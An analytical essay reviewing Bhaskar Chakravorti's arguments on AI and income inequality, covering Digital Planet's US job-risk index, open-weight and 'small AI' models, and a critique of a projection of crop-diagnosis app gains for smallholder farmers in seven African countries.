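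For the income divide, Chakravorti relies on forecasts that differ widely. He cites the IMF's estimate that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs and the economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that it will profitably perform 5 percent of tasks within a decade. Not all trials have found that AI widens gaps. An AI navigation system narrowed the productivity gap between high- and low-skilled taxi drivers by 14 percent. In Kenya, however, an AI business adviser helped owners who were already doing well but lowered the performance of those who were struggling, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them. AI may narrow gaps when the task is simple and users can follow the advice as given, and widen them when users have to judge the advice for themselves.

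The American AI Jobs Risk Index comes from Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, which covers only the United States. The researchers first scored each occupation's exposure by combining three older measures: how far language models can affect its tasks, how well it suits machine learning, and how closely advances in AI match the abilities it needs. According to Digital Planet's *Methodology for AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk*, they weighted the measures at about 46, 36 and 18 percent using principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures the most variation in the data. This avoids choosing the weights by hand, but a measure that captures a lot of variation isn't necessarily good at predicting job losses.

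They then estimated vulnerability, the chance that exposure leads to a lost job, under faster and slower adoption. In the middle case, about 6 percent of American jobs are vulnerable, including 18 percent in the information industry and 16 percent in finance. Vulnerability reaches 57 percent for writers and 55 percent for computer programmers. Lost income could range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The outcome depends heavily on 4.9 million workers in 33 occupations, whose estimated risk rises from under 10 percent to over 40 percent as adoption speeds up.

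These results don't show that AI will widen income inequality in the United States. If well-paid programmers lose their jobs and low-paid kitchen staff keep theirs, pay could become more equal, though lower on average. Inequality would rise if the savings went to shareholders, or if the programmers took worse jobs and pushed down wages there. Digital Planet doesn't estimate either effect, and it leaves out new jobs.

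The American study also makes the global argument harder to defend. In it, Digital Planet says exposure measures "how reachable a job is by AI, not necessarily how replaceable", and expects the heaviest losses in rich, highly exposed places such as Silicon Valley. In the 2025 article, high exposure was the reason to expect rich countries to gain. Both could be true if national output rises while many office workers lose their jobs, but then exposure alone isn't enough to predict which countries will gain overall.

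## His remedies: small AI, open models and a study of African farmers

Chakravorti directs most of his advice at companies because he expects governments to put AI regulation aside. In his 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, he supports the business case with a study in which 36 percent of 350 companies had already lost money because of AI bias. He also cites the American property company Zillow, which bought homes based on its own AI valuations and wrote off $300 million eight months later.

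In both examples, the mistake hurt the company that made it. Inequality between countries usually doesn't hurt companies in this way. A company that never builds anything for Malawian farmers loses very little, because those farmers have little to spend. So the commercial argument is weakest for the people Chakravorti is most concerned about.

### What companies can do

He gives executives three "levers": technologies, institutions and markets. He fears that AI's gains will go mostly to rich countries, and for this global divide the levers are open-weight models, shared public tools and products for unmet needs.

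Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A company in Lagos can run the model on its own or rented machines, train it further on local records, and keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or the US government tightens its rules. Chakravorti recommends such models as a hedge against restrictions and reliance on one supplier. His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models he described as almost as good as the best closed ones at a fraction of the cost.

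The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. That lag hardly matters for a tool that identifies cassava disease or answers a pregnant woman's questions. Adapting a model to its task or language often matters more. The World Bank points to a small model that did better than larger ones at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, and to SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages that sometimes beats the largest global models in those languages.

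Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but they have no guarantee of getting the next one. A Chinese lab could stop publishing its models for commercial reasons or because Beijing told it to. Chakravorti acknowledges that open tools can also bring security weaknesses, and suggests checking them with programs such as Dependabot and Snyk. Those programs look for known flaws in software packages, so they wouldn't show whether a model gives slanted answers or learned hidden behaviour in training.

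He names several bodies for shared tools, including the International Computation and AI Network, which promotes access to AI worldwide, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software, data and models. The alliance also supports "tiered openness", under which a developer can share some parts of a system more freely than others. Such sharing could save a start-up from building everything itself, but he doesn't say how much computing time or how many working tools these bodies have delivered.

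His examples of unmet needs include plant-disease identification in Africa, remote care for expectant mothers in India, diabetes support in Mexico and forest monitoring in Brazil. He thinks meeting all four could earn money in other countries too.

### The case for small AI

In his summary of his October 2025 *Foreign Policy* article, Chakravorti contrasts close to $3 trillion of spending on big AI by 2029 with the needs of the 6.7 billion people in the developing world. He says these people trust AI more than people elsewhere do, and he estimates that the market for small AI there is worth at least $200 billion. He calls big AI "a pursuit of power without purpose" and wants "good enough" power instead.

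The two sums aren't directly comparable, since one is several years of investment and the other is possible sales over a period he doesn't specify. Even so, $200 billion is only about $30 for each of the 6.7 billion people. That can sustain a business whose product costs almost nothing to deliver, such as a text message, but it leaves little money for training staff, visiting villages or fixing a tool that fails.

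He also presents big and small AI as rivals for the same money, but according to the World Bank, developers typically make small models by adapting larger ones. If the crash he expects came, the labs that give their models away might be among the first to stop, and the makers of small tools would have to rely on ageing models.

"Small AI" has several meanings. According to Digital Planet, Chakravorti distinguished it from big AI by use, data needs, scope and complexity in an interview with the World Bank. In its flagship report, the Bank counts as small AI models with few parameters, tools that do one narrow task, and even a large model in a distant data centre if people can reach it from a basic phone by voice call or text. Users of the last kind don't need a good device, but their country remains just as dependent on foreign computing power.

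### Crop diagnosis in seven African countries

Chakravorti's most detailed evidence for small AI comes from *Getting Real About AI for the Bottom-of-the-Pyramid*, a 2024 Digital Planet study that he wrote with three colleagues. It concerns apps that identify pests and diseases from a photograph. The researchers based their model on one of these, Plantix. A farmer photographs a sick plant and receives a diagnosis and advice on treatment and prevention, if necessary as audio in a local language.

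The researchers chose countries that their own digital index rated as well placed to use AI and where farming makes up at least a fifth of the economy. They also added Côte d'Ivoire because of its cocoa. The study therefore provides little evidence about less connected countries such as Chad. For each country, they took the five most important crops and estimated how many smallholder farmers grow them.

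They had no figures on how many of these farmers would use such an app, so they estimated adoption from two other numbers, the smartphone share of mobile connections and the share of rural adults who make or receive digital payments. They did this for three scenarios:

- With no new policy, adoption equals the smartphone share multiplied by the rural payment share.
- With light policy, rural people make digital payments as often as urban people do.
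- With strong policy, everyone in the countryside who makes digital payments also has a smartphone.

In Côte d'Ivoire, smartphones make up 56 percent of connections and 43 percent of rural adults use digital payments. Multiplying the two gives 24 percent, or about 369,700 early adopters. The researchers then assumed that the app would raise each adopter's yield by 18.6 percent and that the farmer would sell the extra crop. The added income comes to about $73 per farmer per planting cycle, which they say would pay for a year of elementary school. Together, the early adopters would earn $27 million more, and the whole economy would take in $113 million.

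The projected gain across the seven countries is $2.7 billion without new policy, with $653 million going to farmers. Strong policy is projected to raise the total to $6.1 billion and the farmers' share to about $1.5 billion.

| Country | Adoption, no new policy | Adoption, strong policy | Rural people online | Gain per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 24% | 43% | 39% | $73 |
| Ethiopia | 5% | 13% | 29% | $175 |
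| Kenya | 34% | 74% | 35% | $97 |
| Nigeria | 11% | 24% | 31% | $134 |
| Rwanda | 10% | 24% | 30% | $59 |
| Tanzania | 20% | 45% | 25% | $37 |
| Uganda | 24% | 58% | 25% | $48 |

The researchers recommend extending rural electricity, improving internet access, making smartphones cheaper, teaching practical literacy, building trust through people farmers already know, and developing a local "AI culture". Most of this is work for governments. A year later Chakravorti was telling companies to act because governments wouldn't, but app developers can't bring electricity to rural Tanzania, where 22 percent of people have it.

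### Testing the projection

These figures are a projection that depends almost entirely on the 18.6 percent. The researchers got that number by multiplying the app's accuracy, 93 percent, by the share of the crop they assumed farmers could save, 20 percent. The accuracy figure came from Plantix itself. For the 20 percent, they cite an article about pests destroying up to 40 percent of the world's crops, but the article doesn't show how much of that loss a phone app could prevent.

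A gain of that size is possible. The researchers put African losses to pests at half the crop, and if that is right, an 18.6 percent larger harvest would require saving a little under a fifth of what farmers now lose. But the calculation assumes that every correct diagnosis saves the crop. The farmer also has to notice the problem early, find the right treatment in a local shop, afford it and apply it properly. Some diseases can't be treated once they show on the leaves, and an experienced farmer may have recognised others without the app.

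Accuracy may also be lower in the field. The World Bank describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A farmer with a cheap camera and a half-eaten leaf could easily have the same trouble. But the Bank also reports that Nuru, the app used in Kenya, diagnosed a diseased leaf better than agricultural advisers did. That result is encouraging for diagnosis, though it doesn't show how much more the farmer harvested.

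The adoption estimates are generous. Digital Planet assumes that every farmer who makes digital payments on a smartphone is able and willing to use the app. It says the app needs an internet connection but leaves internet access out of the formula. Even with no new policy, the estimates for Kenya and Uganda would require nearly everyone in the countryside who is online to adopt the app. With strong policy, the estimates for four of the seven countries exceed the share of rural people who were online at the time of the study.

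Better internet access is one of the six recommendations, so those higher figures aren't impossible. But the adoption formula doesn't include electricity, internet access, literacy or AI culture. Digital Planet credits its policies with an extra $3.4 billion, but that figure is the value of giving a smartphone to every rural person who already makes digital payments. The researchers don't subtract the cost of the phones or the power lines.

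The economy-wide total is the least informative number in the study. Digital Planet attributes it to "ripple effects" through transport, storage and trade, but the researchers calculated it by pricing the same extra crops at the average export price. They set the farmer's price at 24 percent of the export price, so the total is always about 4.2 times what farmers receive (1 / 0.24).

The 24 percent comes from research on maize in Kenya and Uganda, where farmers received between 15 and 33 percent of the retail price. The researchers took the midpoint and applied it to export prices, not retail prices, for every crop from cocoa to tomatoes. Nigeria accounts for more than 60 percent of the projected total. Export prices are a poor guide to the value of its two biggest crops, yams and cassava, because Nigerians mostly eat them rather than export them.

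The researchers also assumed that prices would stay the same however much farmers grew. That matters little when few farmers adopt the app, as in Nigeria, where 11 percent adoption would raise smallholders' output by about 2 percent. With strong policy in Kenya, 74 percent adoption would raise output by nearly 14 percent, and a price fall of about 12 percent would then wipe out smallholders' gain as a group. Those without the app would be worse off. Trade would limit the fall, and poor families who buy food would benefit from it, but the $6.1 billion depends on prices not falling.

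The projected gains also leave out the cost of treatment. If pesticide cost $30 per planting cycle, an Ivorian farmer would keep $43 of the projected gain and a Tanzanian only $7. Digital Planet suggests that farmers who already spray might save money by spraying more precisely, but those who buy almost nothing for their fields face a new expense. In Uganda, only 4.4 percent of households use fertiliser.

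Each country's gain per farmer is the same in all three scenarios, so the last farmer to adopt gains as much as the first. That seems unlikely, since late adopters will tend to be poorer, less literate and further from a shop. The gain also rises in proportion to land, so a farmer with two hectares earns twice as much from the app as a neighbour with one, and can more easily pay for the phone and the chemicals. The researchers do allow for one kind of inequality, estimating that 19 percent of women farmers in Côte d'Ivoire would be early adopters, compared with 27 percent of men.

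The best figure to take from the study is probably the $653 million for early adopters, read as an upper limit on their extra sales. Even a third of that would be a decent return from an app that costs a smartphone owner little or nothing. A trial that offered the app to randomly chosen villages and compared their harvests and profits with those of other villages would give a much more reliable estimate.

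### Small AI in clinics and classrooms

The World Bank says it is supporting small AI by reducing policy barriers, helping private firms to test and expand such tools, and strengthening the foundations they need. Its president, Ajay Banga, is a former head of Mastercard, whose inclusion centre paid for the African farming study. He told NDTV at Davos that few developing countries other than perhaps India and China have the computing power, electricity, data and skilled people that large models need. In Singapore in May 2026 he gave the example of a farmer in Uttar Pradesh using small AI by photographing a diseased leaf on an old phone, according to Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs ‘Small AI’ for farmers, rural communities* (2026).

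That is almost exactly Chakravorti's case, and the Bank's flagship report cites him when it defines small AI. The Bank's other examples are more useful as evidence because some of them measured results:

- In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often.
- Pupils in Ghana who used a maths tutor called Rori for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a full year of learning in eight months, at about $5 each.
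- An Indian tool that listens to coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people when screening for tuberculosis, though that figure comes from its developer and doesn't reveal how many healthy people it flagged as well.

Good evidence of this kind is still scarce. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. It also concedes that building AI around the electricity, connections and skills a country already has limits how much AI can achieve there. A government satisfied with small AI might put off building the power lines and schools that would let people do more.

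Small AI can also be expensive to make. In *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly* (2026), a developer whose team shrank a drug-authentication model to fit on Android phones reports that this was harder than building the cloud version, because the team had to work out which parameters mattered for its particular users and conditions. The developer complains that funders assume small AI needs only a small budget. Developers have an interest in larger grants, but the economics support this complaint. Whoever builds a tool pays most of the cost before anyone uses it, and the more closely the tool fits one crop or language, the fewer users share that cost. A general-purpose model costs much more to build, but a billion users share that cost.

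A large model may also do the job well enough. According to the World Bank, more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, and the latest models are getting better at languages such as Mali's 13 official ones. Many of those users may be fairly well off, and using a chatbot doesn't prove that it helps, but people in developing countries evidently find some use for large models.

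The better argument for small tools in schools is that they can reach more pupils. As of 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet, according to the World Bank. An AI tutor that works over a weak network can help pupils whom an ordinary chatbot can't reach. But reaching more people doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between them. The AI adviser in Kenya worked through WhatsApp, yet it benefited only the businesses that were already doing well.
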